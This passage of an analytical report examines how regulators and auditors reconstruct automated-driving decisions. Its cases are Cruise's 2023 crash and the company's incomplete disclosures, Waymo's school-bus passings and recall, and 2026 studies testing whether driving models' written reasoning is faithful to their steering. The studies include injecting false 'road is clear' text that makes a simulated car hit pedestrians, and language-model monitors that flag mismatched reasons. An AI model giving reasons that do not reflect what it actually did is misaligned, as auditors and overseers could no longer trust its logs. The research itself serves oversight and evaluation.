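A cautious rule could have used this history without the car having to identify her again. If a tracked pedestrian disappears close to the car and the car then detects a collision, the car could stay stopped until a person has looked at the cameras. Koopman recommends at least a brief wait for remote staff. They connected within five seconds of the impact, so the car would have waited about three seconds before someone could start looking. Exponent's comparison with a human driver also supports waiting. Exponent said an attentive driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

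The company therefore has to store more than the inputs to its rules. If Cruise had kept only the values its software used to choose the manoeuvre, the log would have shown a minor side collision followed by a routine pull-over.

### How the record moved through the company

Within seconds of the crash, the car sent a three-second clip to Cruise's remote assistance centre in Arizona. About three minutes later, it sent a 14-second clip that showed the Nissan hitting the woman and throwing her in front of the Cruise car. Neither clip showed the dragging.

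The remote staff also had a live connection. In interview notes from about a week later, one operator recalled that "you could see and hear the bumps", and another that the car was already pulling over. The first also remembered the woman on the hood of the Cruise car, but according to Exponent she landed face down on the road. Quinn Emanuel learned who the two operators were only after Cruise had laid off about a quarter of its staff. One then declined to be interviewed, and the other didn't reply.

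Other evidence was slow to reach the people who needed it. A contractor at the scene took more than 100 photos and videos, some showing a trail of blood along the car's path. These were in Cruise's incident database by 2:23 a.m. The complete record of the crash, a 45-second video from nine cameras, was ready at 2:14 a.m., but the system didn't notify staff until 6:28 a.m., after processing all the car's data. Meanwhile, an engineer looked through data from the remote session and worked out that the car had moved. He told colleagues at 3:45 a.m., more than six hours after the crash.

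These were partly failures of logging. The automatic clips ended too early, and unrelated files delayed the alert for the full video. But by the time Cruise met its regulators later that morning, the company had the video and more than 100 employees knew about the dragging. Cruise then failed to disclose a substantially complete record.

### What Cruise showed and told officials

Cruise planned to play the full video at each meeting and answer any questions, which staff described as letting the video "speak for itself". Cruise's main regulators were the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which oversees vehicle safety nationally, and two California agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licensed the driverless cars, and the Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) allowed Cruise to charge for rides. The table follows Quinn Emanuel's account.

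| Audience | First briefing, October 3 | Received or saw the full video |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | Video kept freezing or blacking out; Cruise didn't mention the dragging | October 3, about three hours later |
| DMV and highway patrol | Cruise and the DMV disagree about which video played; Cruise didn't mention the dragging | October 13 |
| CPUC | Telephone call; Cruise didn't mention the dragging | October 19 |
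| City transport, police and fire officials | Video played properly several times; officials asked about the second movement and Cruise confirmed it | October 3, at the meeting |
| Reporters | Shorter clip that ended around the moment of impact | Not shown |

The city officials noticed the car's movement at once, which suggests that the video could inform viewers without explanation when it played properly. Cruise's plan to rely on the video failed when the connection did, because regulators couldn't ask about a movement they didn't know had happened. Cruise's staff had reason to notice the problem, since they had prepared an answer about the movement for the NHTSA meeting and afterwards edited their notes to mark that question as "not discussed".

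Cruise recorded the car's movements to a hundredth of a second but had no record of what it showed the DMV the day after the crash, and nobody can now establish what the DMV saw. The DMV says the video ended when the car first stopped. All but one of the Cruise staff who attended the meeting say they showed the full video, though several recall connection problems. A forensic examination of the presenter's computer confirmed that he had the full video and shared his screen for more than 20 minutes, but it did not establish which file he played.

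Every clip was genuine, so a hash chain would not have solved this. The 14-second version was misleading only because of where it ended. A regulator can guard against this by specifying where the recording must start and end, as the DMV did on October 10. It asked for nine camera views, from 60 seconds before contact until police told the remote operator to disable the car. Cruise first showed a nine-minute video with six views, which left out the low front cameras that showed the impact and the pull-over most clearly. The DMV objected and received the nine-camera version the same day, but only the 45-second one.

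### The written reports

A technical problem could explain why the video froze, but not why Cruise's written reports left out the dragging. NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes within a day and to update the report on the tenth day. Its form calls for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, Cruise omitted the dragging from its reports of October 3 and October 11 and first included it in the updated report of November 3.

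A paralegal wrote the first two reports and said he hadn't known about the dragging when he filed the first. Koopman writes that a deputy general counsel and a communications director approved the first draft. According to notes from a meeting that same morning, the deputy general counsel considered the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly". The ten-day report stated there were no updates, and no lawyer appears to have reviewed it. Cruise's written answer to the CPUC on October 19 mentioned the pull-over but not the dragging, which the attached video showed.

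Cruise gave reporters the least accurate account. Its communications team had drafted a statement that the car "came to a complete stop immediately" after the impact, which the team believed at the time. The team was still giving journalists this statement on the afternoon of October 3, after senior leaders had discussed the dragging and decided not to correct the public account.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, citing the car's behaviour and the failure to disclose it. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million civil penalty over the two reports.

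### The question of intent

Quinn Emanuel concluded in January 2024 that the evidence it had reviewed "does not establish" that Cruise's leaders or employees meant to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude. Its best argument is that a company trying to hide the dragging would hardly have sent the full video to NHTSA the same day. But the firm also found some evidence that two senior employees were relieved when the DMV didn't notice the dragging, and it interviewed no regulators. Cruise accepted the conclusions, said it had failed to meet the justifiable expectations of regulators, and promised to act on every recommendation.

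In November 2024, Cruise admitted to a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, and prosecutors put the case on hold for three years on condition that the company complied with the agreement. This admission is stronger evidence about the written report than the earlier finding, but it doesn't establish what each employee intended during the video calls.

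In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith argues that Cruise misled the public and that at some point this became intentional. He considers the company's treatment of the press the clearest case. Cruise's decision to leave a false statement uncorrected supports his argument.

### The recall and the redactions

In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. It described the defect as a collision detection system that could make a car pull over when it should stay still, for instance after hitting someone low on the ground in front of it. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the agency's investigation, quotes Cruise's statement that a car with the new software would have remained stationary on October 2, but describes no test of that claim. By then Cruise had stopped operating, and none of its driving software was in use on public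 roads.

Outsiders can't easily check the claim either. Exponent relied on data and documents from Cruise and says it can't guarantee that they were accurate or complete. The published version of its report is also heavily redacted to protect what Cruise calls confidential business information. Smith complains that Cruise blacked out even the number of cameras on the car. Koopman assumes that the hidden passages don't contradict the visible ones, but calls this optimistic. He advises readers to treat both reports as written to portray Cruise as favourably as possible.

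The redactions cover most of the analysis of what the software did after the impact, as well as three tables, including their titles, in the section on how it responded to collisions. Those tables may well contain the rule that made the software respond to a side impact by pulling over. The NTSB published enough of Uber's rules for a reader to recompute parts of the Tempe crash, but for the San Francisco crash the reader has to rely on Cruise's and Exponent's accounts of how the recorded label led to the action.

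## Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses, 2025 and 2026

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off, and stay stopped until the bus turns off its flashing red lights and folds in its stop arm, a small stop sign that swings out from its side. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly passed buses in Austin, Texas, and Atlanta, Georgia, while these signals were on. Unlike Cruise, which left the worst part of its crash out of its reports, Waymo gave regulators a short explanation of the cause. By then it had already changed the software, but its cars kept passing stopped buses.

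### An old rule with a new input

Waymo's explanation is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which the company submitted on December 10. Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. If the software judged that the car was blocking one, it could make the car move on. This is sensible when a taxi has stopped in front of a bus that is about to pull out.

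According to Waymo, the feature had not caused this problem until a software release dated August 20, 2025, changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, a car that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus sometimes judged that it was impeding the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on while the stop arm was still out.

The table is a simplified version of the rule, reconstructed from Waymo's description.

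| Bus signals on? | Car judged to be in the way? | Before the fix | After the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Stay stopped | Stay stopped |
| Yes | Yes | Drive on | Stay stopped |
| No | Yes | Drive on | Drive on |

An auditor who compared the rule before and after the August release would have found no difference. They would have found nothing wrong by replaying an incident either, because the rule turns a stored judgment of "in the way: yes" into "drive on". The fault came from the judgment, which seems to have changed with the new prediction method. The software seems to have rarely or never judged a car to be in the way of a loading school bus before the change, but it did so often enough afterward for the cars to receive 12 traffic citations.

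A review that checked every combination of inputs, however unlikely, might have caught the problem in advance. The reviewer could have seen that a car should not drive on while the bus's signals are on. Koopman points out in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that a loading bus won't leave until it has closed its door and turned off its signals, so the car has no reason to move.

Waymo's new software no longer ranks getting out of the way above staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo doesn't mention changing the prediction method back, so the cars may still misjudge whether they are in the way, but that error should no longer make them pass a bus. This fix is more reliable than a better prediction would be because it works however often the prediction is wrong, but the software still has to recognise that the bus's signals are on.

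The recall report gives little detail on how trained models and written rules fit together in Waymo's cars. Driverless cars usually predict other road users' behaviour with a trained model, so the judgment that the car was "in the way" probably came from one or depended on one. The feature that acted on that judgment may have been a written rule. Waymo writes that the software "determined" that the car might be impeding the bus and then "reasoned that it should proceed", but this could also be an engineer's interpretation of what a trained model did. Koopman speculates that Waymo had moved to end-to-end machine learning, which the next section covers, and calls the company "cagey" about this. If Waymo had done so, the two-step explanation would be closer to a stated reason than to a record of the decision.

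### Eight weeks from the first event to the fix

NHTSA's investigation began with a news report. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a Waymo car in Atlanta approached a stopped bus from a side street on September 22. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and continued along the other side. Waymo's first known case of the fault has the same date, but neither document states that they are the same event.

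| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 20, 2025 | Date of the release with the new prediction method |
| Mid-September | The release reaches most of the fleet |
| September 22 | A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then drives on before the stop arm is in |
| September 25 to November 14 | Period of the 12 citations that Waymo links to the fault |
| October | Engineers analyse a rise in passings and identify the cause |
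| October 17 | NHTSA opens its investigation |
| October 30 | A Waymo safety committee decides on an urgent fix |
| November 5 to 17 | The fix reaches all affected cars |
| December 2 | Waymo's safety board decides on a recall |
| December 10 | Waymo files the recall, which covers 3,067 vehicles |

Waymo's internal audit was fairly quick. Its monitoring detected the September 22 event without a citation, though the company recognised only later that it was the first of a series. A single odd decision is hard to interpret, but a rising rate of them suggests that something has changed, and the release history narrows down the possible causes.

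The recall took longer. On November 24, the director of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo by email whether it had a fix and planned to file a recall for it (Topka, 2025). Eight days later, the company's safety board decided to file one.

The Austin school district (Austin ISD, 2025) wrote to Waymo on November 20 that it knew of 19 illegal passings since the start of the school year. Five happened after a November 5 letter in which Waymo gave assurances about its software updates. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district concluded that the updates were not working and demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road during the hours when school buses run.

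Those five passings don't establish that the fix had failed. The most recent was on November 14, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, and some cars didn't get the fix until November 17. To settle this, an auditor would need to know which software each car was running, and NHTSA later asked Waymo for that information. Waymo's letter, sent on the first day of the 13-day rollout, gave the district good reason to think the work was finished.

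*Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reported that when Waymo announced the recall on December 5, it said it believed its recent fixes were sufficient and that it would not suspend service. The district had counted 20 citations by December 1, according to a CBS News report quoted in *Waymo Issues Recall Over Software Allowing For Illegal Maneuvers* (The Truth About Cars). Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault, so at least eight had another cause or one the company had not established.

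Koopman objects to the recall because, he writes, the cars in many of the videos didn't visibly stop or even slow down. Waymo's explanation of why waiting cars set off again doesn't obviously explain why others never waited. Koopman accuses the company of giving an incomplete account. The cars may also have had more than one fault, one of which Waymo had diagnosed correctly.

### A question to a person in Michigan

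The best-documented case happened on January 12, 2026, eight weeks after Waymo finished installing the fix. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. Shortly before eight on a clear morning, a school bus stopped on a street in Austin with two through lanes in each direction. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

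After it stopped, the Waymo car sent the company's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed in the lane to its right. Then a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed.

Auditors rarely get a record this clear. The question shows which fact the software needed, and the person's answer was wrong. The record also suggests why the November fix didn't help. The repaired rule keeps a car stopped if the bus's signals are on, but the person had just answered that they weren't. If the software treated that answer as fact, the rule could have worked as intended and still let the car go.

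The exchange doesn't show why the assistant was wrong. The question combines two others, whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are on. "No" could mean that the assistant took it for another kind of bus, thought the lights were off, or couldn't see them. The lights were strobing, so a still image might have caught them between flashes, though the stop arms should have been visible. The assistant may also have seen other drivers going past and concluded that the bus wasn't loading. These are guesses, and choosing between them would require the images on the assistant's screen, the instructions for answering, and the time the assistant took to answer.

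An auditor could run a version of an intervention test on the human part of the system, in which the company shows the stored images and the original question to 20 other assistants who don't know what happened. If most of them also answer "No", the images or the wording are probably at fault, but if nearly all answer "Yes", the first assistant probably made an individual mistake. Splitting the question in two and repeating the test with new assistants would show how much the wording matters.

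Waymo could have designed the exchange more cautiously, because a wrong "no" can put a child in danger while a wrong "yes" only makes the car wait briefly. It could have given the assistant a third option, "can't tell", that kept the car where it was. The software could also have weighed the answer against its own reading of the signals, which the NTSB's account doesn't include. If the software had already put the probability that the signals were on at 90%, one contrary answer from a person should not have been enough to send the car forward, at least without a second opinion.

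The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) goes beyond the evidence. When the NTSB published its account on March 3, it had not determined a cause and was still investigating all aspects of the incident. The record shows that a person gave the wrong answer, but Waymo chose the question, the images and the rule applied to the reply. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

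### What the regulator asked to see

Almost six weeks before the January incident, NHTSA (2025) had asked Waymo how its software and remote staff decide that a car may pass a stopped school bus. The letter also requested evidence about each earlier incident:

- the software version, specific enough to identify individual updates
- video from at least 30 seconds before the possible violation to at least 30 seconds after it
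- all video of any part that remote staff played
- a synchronised display of the car's planned path and the paths it had predicted for other road users
- a brief explanation of the decisions that led to the violation

Together these items come close to a decision record. The display of paths is especially useful because NHTSA could use it to check Waymo's explanation against values the software computed at the time. Waymo says its cars judged that they were impeding a bus or another priority vehicle. If that is right, the predictions may show, for example, a stationary bus about to pull out.

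The public may not see the answers. NHTSA asked many of the same questions in a separate investigation of a Waymo car that struck a child in Santa Monica, California. It also asked where the remote staff were and how much delay their connection added. The published copy of Waymo's reply includes the questions but not the answers.

### Cameras on the buses

Much of the evidence against Waymo came from equipment it didn't control. Every Austin school bus has several cameras to catch drivers who pass illegally, and the system automatically sends the footage for review, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. An auditor can check Waymo's log against this footage, which serves the same purpose as the bank statement in the refund example.

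Unlike the log, the cameras show that a car passed a bus and where the children were, but they don't show what the software had judged. Koopman attributes the concentration of reports in Austin to the cameras there, since reports from Atlanta depended on someone happening to catch a car passing a bus. A city without bus cameras could have just as many of these incidents and hardly any reports.

Koopman also uses the district's figures to compare Waymo with human drivers. He calculates 12 violations for every 100 Waymo cars in Austin (24 violations from a fleet of about 200), against roughly one for every 100 cars with human drivers. This probably exaggerates the difference, because a taxi may drive for most of the day and meet far more school buses than a private car. A fairer comparison would use the number of stopped buses each car encountered, which NHTSA asked Waymo to supply.

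The district also reported that about 98% of the drivers who received a ticket in the first semester did not get a second. A driver can change their behaviour the day after a ticket, but Waymo's cars share their software, so one car passing a stopped school bus is evidence about all the cars running the same version. The risk remains until the company changes the software.

### The query of November 2026

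On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, which examines whether an earlier recall fixed the problem. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles, almost three-quarters of those the company owns. NHTSA found that most of the incidents happened after November 2025, when Waymo said the fix was complete. The agency will assess whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

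NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), which draws on the agency's filing. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" to how its cars behave around school buses and had "received no citations since March".

NHTSA's finding shows that the problem continued after the fix, but the fix may still have reduced it. The district's letter put the rate in Austin at 1.5 passings a week over about the first 13 weeks of the school year, or 19 or 20 in total. If the fix had cut the rate to one a week, there would have been 23 more passings in the remaining 23 weeks of a 36-week school year. Most passings would then have come after the fix, even though it had cut the rate by a third. Austin's count did slow down. According to School Transportation News'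 *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, it rose from 19 to 24 by the middle of January, an increase of five in about eight weeks that included school holidays.

Waymo's reply is also compatible with NHTSA's finding. The later incidents may have happened mostly before March, or in places where nobody issued a citation. The months since March include the summer holidays, when there are few school buses to pass. The absence of citations is encouraging in Austin, where every bus has cameras, but it is much weaker evidence about other cities.

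The recall report's explanation may be correct even though the passings continued, since the later ones may have had other causes, as the January incident suggests. Waymo's logs should allow NHTSA to check whether the November fix worked. It failed if cars with the new software still judged themselves to be in the way and drove on while the signals were on. Otherwise it worked, and the remaining passings have other causes, such as wrong answers from remote staff or cars that never recognised the signals. Footage from the buses can't distinguish these cases, because a passing car looks the same from outside whatever the reason it passed.

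## Driving models that write a reason before they steer

The investigators in Tempe could trace Uber's error to a rule because the software passed labels and predicted paths from one stage to the next. Developers are increasingly replacing such stages with a single trained model, whose log has no labels or rules for an auditor to check. Some of these models write a sentence of reasoning before each movement, which an auditor can read. In 2026, several research groups tested whether these sentences affect the driving.

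### Why developers give up readable stages

*Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) reports that modular stacks are still the main approach in automated driving. The modules exchange values in a fixed format, so engineers can test or replace one module without re-examining the whole system.

The fixed format also discards information. Kapse (2026) points out in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* that a perception module typically passes on only a box around each object and a label, so the planner can't use anything else in the image. Ullrich and colleagues describe a street with a school on one side and a waiting school bus on the other, just after lessons have ended. The lane ahead is as clear as on a motorway, but a careful driver would slow down because children may step out between parked cars. A modular system needs a value that represents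 this danger and a rule that acts on it.

An end-to-end model can learn to use any detail in the images that helps it drive, because training adjusts all the processing from camera to steering together. Kapse describes an early example, ALVINN, a 1989 network with only 29 hidden units that steered a vehicle using images from a camera and a laser range finder.

The size of the gain is harder to establish. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) says end-to-end designs perform better overall but remain fragile in rare, dangerous situations. It compares two end-to-end models, one that writes out its reasoning and one that only produces a path. The reasoning model planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult cases. In simulation, it left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters. These figures support adding reasoning to an end-to-end model, but they don't show that such a model drives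 better than a modular stack.

The table shows what an auditor could read in the log after a car brakes for a cyclist.

| Question | Modular stack | End-to-end model | End-to-end model that writes a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the software detect? | Label and position | No entry | Perhaps a mention of the cyclist |
| Where did it expect the cyclist to go? | Predicted path | No entry | Perhaps a phrase |
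| Why did it brake? | The rule and the values it used | No entry | A sentence that may not be faithful |
| What did it plan to do? | Planned path | Planned path | Planned path |

### A sentence and then a path

Alpamayo is a family of vision-language-action models that Nvidia has released for others to use. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in January 2026 that the company had trained it "literally from camera-in to actuation-out", according to Axios' *ChatGPT moment for physical AI* (2026). At each planning step, the model does three things:

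1. It takes in recent images from several cameras and the car's recent motion.
2. It writes a short sentence that connects a decision to a cause, such as "Slow down due to upcoming speed bumps."
3. It produces a path of 64 points, a tenth of a second apart, for the next 6.4 seconds.

All this takes about a tenth of a second. The model writes the sentence before it computes the path, so the sentence can influence the path. But the component that computes the path also has access to the images, so it has what this report calls a bypass, a way to use the images without relying on the sentence.

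Nvidia rewarded the model during training for paths that agreed with its reasoning, and *Alpamayo-R1* reports a 37% improvement in consistency. As with the poker agents, this agreement doesn't show that the reasoning influenced the driving, since a red light in the images could cause the model both to write "stop" and to stop the car.

### Changing the reason

*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, KAIST, 2026) reports intervention tests on four models: AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and the newer Alpamayo 1.5. The researchers kept the images the same, edited the reasoning each model had written, and had the model compute a new path from the edited text.

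Even a harmless change of wording can shift a path a little. For each scene, the researchers therefore also tested a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect. Let *D* be the average distance between matching points on two paths. If *a*₀ is the path from the original text, *a*ₜ the path after an edit and *a*ₚ the path after the paraphrase, the effect of the edit is

Δ = *D*(*a*ₜ, *a*₀) − *D*(*a*ₚ, *a*₀).

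They then blanked the camera images and measured how far the path moved, which gave them a scale for each model.

Suppose the model writes "Nudge left due to the stopped truck blocking the right side", and the edit changes this to "Nudge right due to the stopped truck blocking the left side". If the edited text moves the path by 0.90 metres on average and the paraphrase moves it by 0.26 metres, the effect of the new meaning is the difference, 0.64 metres. Blanking the cameras moves the path by 3.28 metres, so the new meaning has just under 20% of that effect. The 0.90 and 0.26 are invented, but 0.64 and 3.28 metres are the averages for Alpamayo 1.5 with this type of edit.

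The next table gives each effect as a percentage of the effect of blanking the cameras. AutoVLA has two figures because the researchers tested it on two sets of recorded drives.

| Edit to the reasoning | AutoVLA | ORION | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text deleted | 19%, 26% | 7% | 7% | 0% |
| Text replaced with meaningless filler | 17%, 17% | 8% | 1% | 3% |
| Decision taken from another scene | 1%, 4% | 1% | 2% | 14% |
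| Decision rewritten by a language model | 8%, 10% | −1% | 15% | 19% |
| Decision reversed with a template | 1%, 1% | 4% | 3% | 18% |

For AutoVLA and ORION, removing the text or making it meaningless usually changed the path more than stating a different decision did. By contrast, all three changes of decision affected Alpamayo 1.5's path, but deleting the sentence had no more effect than paraphrasing it.

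Manalu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and driving are only weakly connected, but the comparison with blank cameras may make the connection look weaker than it is. A car that followed "nudge right" instead of "nudge left" might end up only a metre or two from its original path, so an average shift of 0.64 metres could be a substantial part of the expected change. A good driving model should also be little affected by a false sentence about a truck that its cameras show. The percentages are useful for comparing edits and models, but they don't measure what share of a decision came from the words.

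### Comparing the stated direction with the path

The KAIST researchers also checked unedited outputs in which the reasoning specified going left or right. AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 cases on one dataset and 66 of 74 on the other. Alpamayo 1.5's path did so in 71 of 155 cases and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121, both close to the rate expected from a coin toss. ORION had too few such cases to judge.

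AutoVLA's text therefore predicted its direction well, even though changing the stated decision had little effect on its path. An auditor who only compared logged reasons with logged movements would rate AutoVLA the most faithful of the three, but the edits suggest that Alpamayo 1.5 relied more on its written reasoning.

The result for the Alpamayo models may be too harsh, because on a bend a path's endpoint doesn't reliably show which way the car moved within its lane. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) gives an example in which Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would nudge left around a rubbish bin. The car did so, moving from 0.96 metres right of the lane's centre to 0.54 metres left of it. But because the road curved right, the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's initial heading, so judged by its endpoint it would seem to contradict what the model wrote. This error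 is much more likely with small nudges than with full turns at a junction.

### Erasing the object from the images

If a model's reasoning mentions a stopped truck, the reasoning should change when the truck is removed from the image. To test this, Manalu and colleagues used image-editing software to erase the object named in the model's reasoning, along with its shadow and reflections. The model then wrote new reasoning and planned a new path. They did this for 425 objects across AutoVLA and the two Alpamayo models, but left out ORION.

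The new reasoning no longer mentioned the missing object, but the path didn't always follow it. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 first wrote that it would nudge right because a stopped truck was blocking the left of its lane. With the truck gone, it wrote that it would nudge left because a vehicle was entering from the right. The path stayed almost the same, so at least one of the two sentences must have described it wrongly. The researchers found such mismatches by inspecting the outputs and don't report how common they were.

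Unlike editing the text, this test needs no access to the model's internal workings, so an auditor only has to be able to run the model on stored images. But it can't show how much of a change in the path comes from the new sentence, because the edited image also affects the path directly.

### A simulator test with a different answer

In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about Alpamayo 1.5. They tested it alongside Alpamayo-R1 and ORION in the driving simulator CARLA.

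ORION's text agreed with its changes of speed in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the situation and the distance to the hazard. To test whether the text caused these changes, the researchers took a text that had accompanied braking and inserted it at every step of a drive on an empty road. It shortened the distance ORION planned to cover in three seconds by 0.44 metres on average. Shuffling the words into nonsense had almost the same effect, 0.43 metres. Replacing the text with repetitions of the word "depicts" shortened the distance by 0.85 metres. So the text affected the braking for reasons other than its meaning.

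The meaning of Alpamayo 1.5's written reasoning affected how it drove. On an empty road, a false sentence about a pedestrian or a car ahead made it plan to travel a shorter distance, and a sentence telling it to accelerate made it plan to travel farther. On another empty route, it kept getting stuck because it wrote about speed bumps and animals that weren't there. It failed to finish in four attempts, but completed the route every time when the researchers replaced its reasoning with an instruction to accelerate.

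The researchers then placed real obstacles in the simulated road and continuously inserted a statement that the road was clear. The car always stopped without this text, but with it the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the road in three out of four. It still stopped every time for a car blocking the lane. The text's influence seems to depend on how clearly the model can see the obstacle, although four trials per condition are too few to establish where the limit lies.

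### Why the studies disagree

The KAIST and Uber results are more similar than their conclusions suggest. Both groups found that ORION's path depended more on whether text was present than on what it meant, and that the text's meaning affected Alpamayo 1.5 more than Alpamayo-R1. They disagree mainly about how strongly it affected Alpamayo 1.5.

The results differ partly because the studies used different measures. Nguyen and colleagues asked whether false text reliably moved the plan in the expected direction, whereas Manalu and colleagues compared the size of the movement with the effect of blanking the cameras. An effect can be highly reliable and still be small compared with that of blanking the cameras.

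The images also differed. Nvidia trained the Alpamayo models on real driving footage, which the KAIST team also used. CARLA's artificial images were unfamiliar to the models and probably made their vision less reliable, giving the text more influence. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat their Alpamayo effect sizes as upper limits. This problem doesn't apply to ORION, which had trained on CARLA images.

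The effect of a false sentence also depends on whether the car carries out each plan. The KAIST team used recorded scenes, so each edit affected only one plan. In a similar open-loop test in CARLA, a false sentence about a car ahead shortened Alpamayo 1.5's planned distance over two seconds by only 0.39 metres. In a closed-loop test, with the same sentence inserted at every step, the car had travelled 20.1 metres less after 5.9 seconds, because each new plan started from a lower speed. A single wrong sentence would have far less effect if the model replaced it a tenth of a second later. An auditor should therefore look for errors that persist across many consecutive log entries.

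A third study, *CausalDriveBench* by Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), appears to contradict both. They replaced Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning with texts that called for incompatible actions, and the model's path didn't change at all. They describe the reasoning of the models they tested this way as "not load-bearing". But they used one scene, which they present only as proof that such cases exist. The images in that scene may have been enough to determine the path, as they were when a stopped car blocked the lane in CARLA.

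The main part of *CausalDriveBench* tests models with questions about which objects affect the car's behaviour. At a green light, for example, the light matters now, a pedestrian on the pavement would matter after stepping into the road, and a parked car may not matter at all. Across 13 models, accuracy on such questions had almost no correlation with the accuracy of the planned paths (*r* = −0.1). The model with the most accurate paths came seventh on the questions. This result is a good reason not to infer safe driving from fluent answers. It doesn't show whether a particular model uses its own reasoning, because it compares different models and the questions differ from the sentences a model writes while driving.

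Nvidia released a successor, Alpamayo 2 Super, in August 2026. None of these tests includes it.

### Training a model to be consistent

Developers can train a model so that its sentences and movements agree more often. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, began by comparing two versions of Alpamayo on 200 driving scenes. Further training had often made the paths more accurate even where the reasoning was no better or had become worse. They then trained their own driving model with the help of Pinocchio, a smaller model that checks each link in the reasoning:

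- whether the description fits the images
- whether the justification fits the description
- whether the chosen manoeuvre fits the justification
- whether the path fits the manoeuvre
- whether the path fits the justification

On about 20,000 scenes from Germany, overall consistency was 61.4%, compared with 43.4% for a version trained only to follow human drivers' paths. However, the path was slightly less accurate, with its average distance from the human driver's path rising about 4%, from 4.17 to 4.32 metres.

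The researchers hoped that consistency would also help in rare emergencies, so they inserted fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. Their model recognised the hazard and responded appropriately in 7.6% of cases, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. Both results are poor, and the difference, roughly five scenes against three, could easily be chance. The inserted hazards were AI-generated images, which neither model had seen in training.

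Google's Gemini also supplied the labels used to train Pinocchio and graded the finished model, so some of the measured improvement may reflect Gemini's standards. More importantly for an auditor, Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a model can write perfectly consistent reasoning and still compute its path some other way. This kind of training makes a log more believable without showing that the logged reasons are the ones the model used to steer.

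### Checking the sentence while driving

A separate program can also compare each sentence with the path that follows it. Yu and colleagues studied this with 150 pairs of sentences and paths from Alpamayo 1.5, all produced in simulations built from real drives.

Annotators first checked the sentences alone and found 50 of them unreliable. In 43 of those, the scene didn't support the claim. In one, for instance, the car was supposed to keep its distance from a vehicle directly ahead, but that vehicle was in the next lane. Among the 100 reliable sentences, 26 came with a path that didn't carry out the stated manoeuvre. Seven of these 26 paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. A mismatch is therefore a useful warning, though most mismatches were harmless.

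The researchers then had language models look for the mismatches. All four models did better when given the car's position relative to its lane, mainly because they stopped mistaking bends in the road for lane changes. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, found 21 of the 26 mismatches and wrongly flagged four of the 74 matching pairs. Used as a safety alarm, it caught seven of the nine unsafe paths but also flagged 18 of the 91 safe ones.

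Speed is a serious obstacle. Alpamayo produces a plan every tenth of a second, but one of the judging models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, typically took 3.75 seconds to check one. A faster model that returns only probabilities took about a tenth of a second, but wrongly flagged 22 of the 74 matching pairs. Requiring two alarms in a row reduces false alarms but also misses more real mismatches. With one small judging model, this raised the share of alarms that were correct from 58% to 88% but lowered the share of mismatches caught from 88% to 60%.

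These delays don't matter in a post hoc audit. An investigator can run the slower, more accurate check overnight on every plan in the log, then examine the flagged ones. But the investigator also has to check the sentences against the images, as the annotators did. If a sentence wrongly describes the road as clear and the car then accelerates, the sentence and the path match. In a separate set of 15 unsafe paths, five were consistent with their sentences, so even a perfect consistency check would have missed them.

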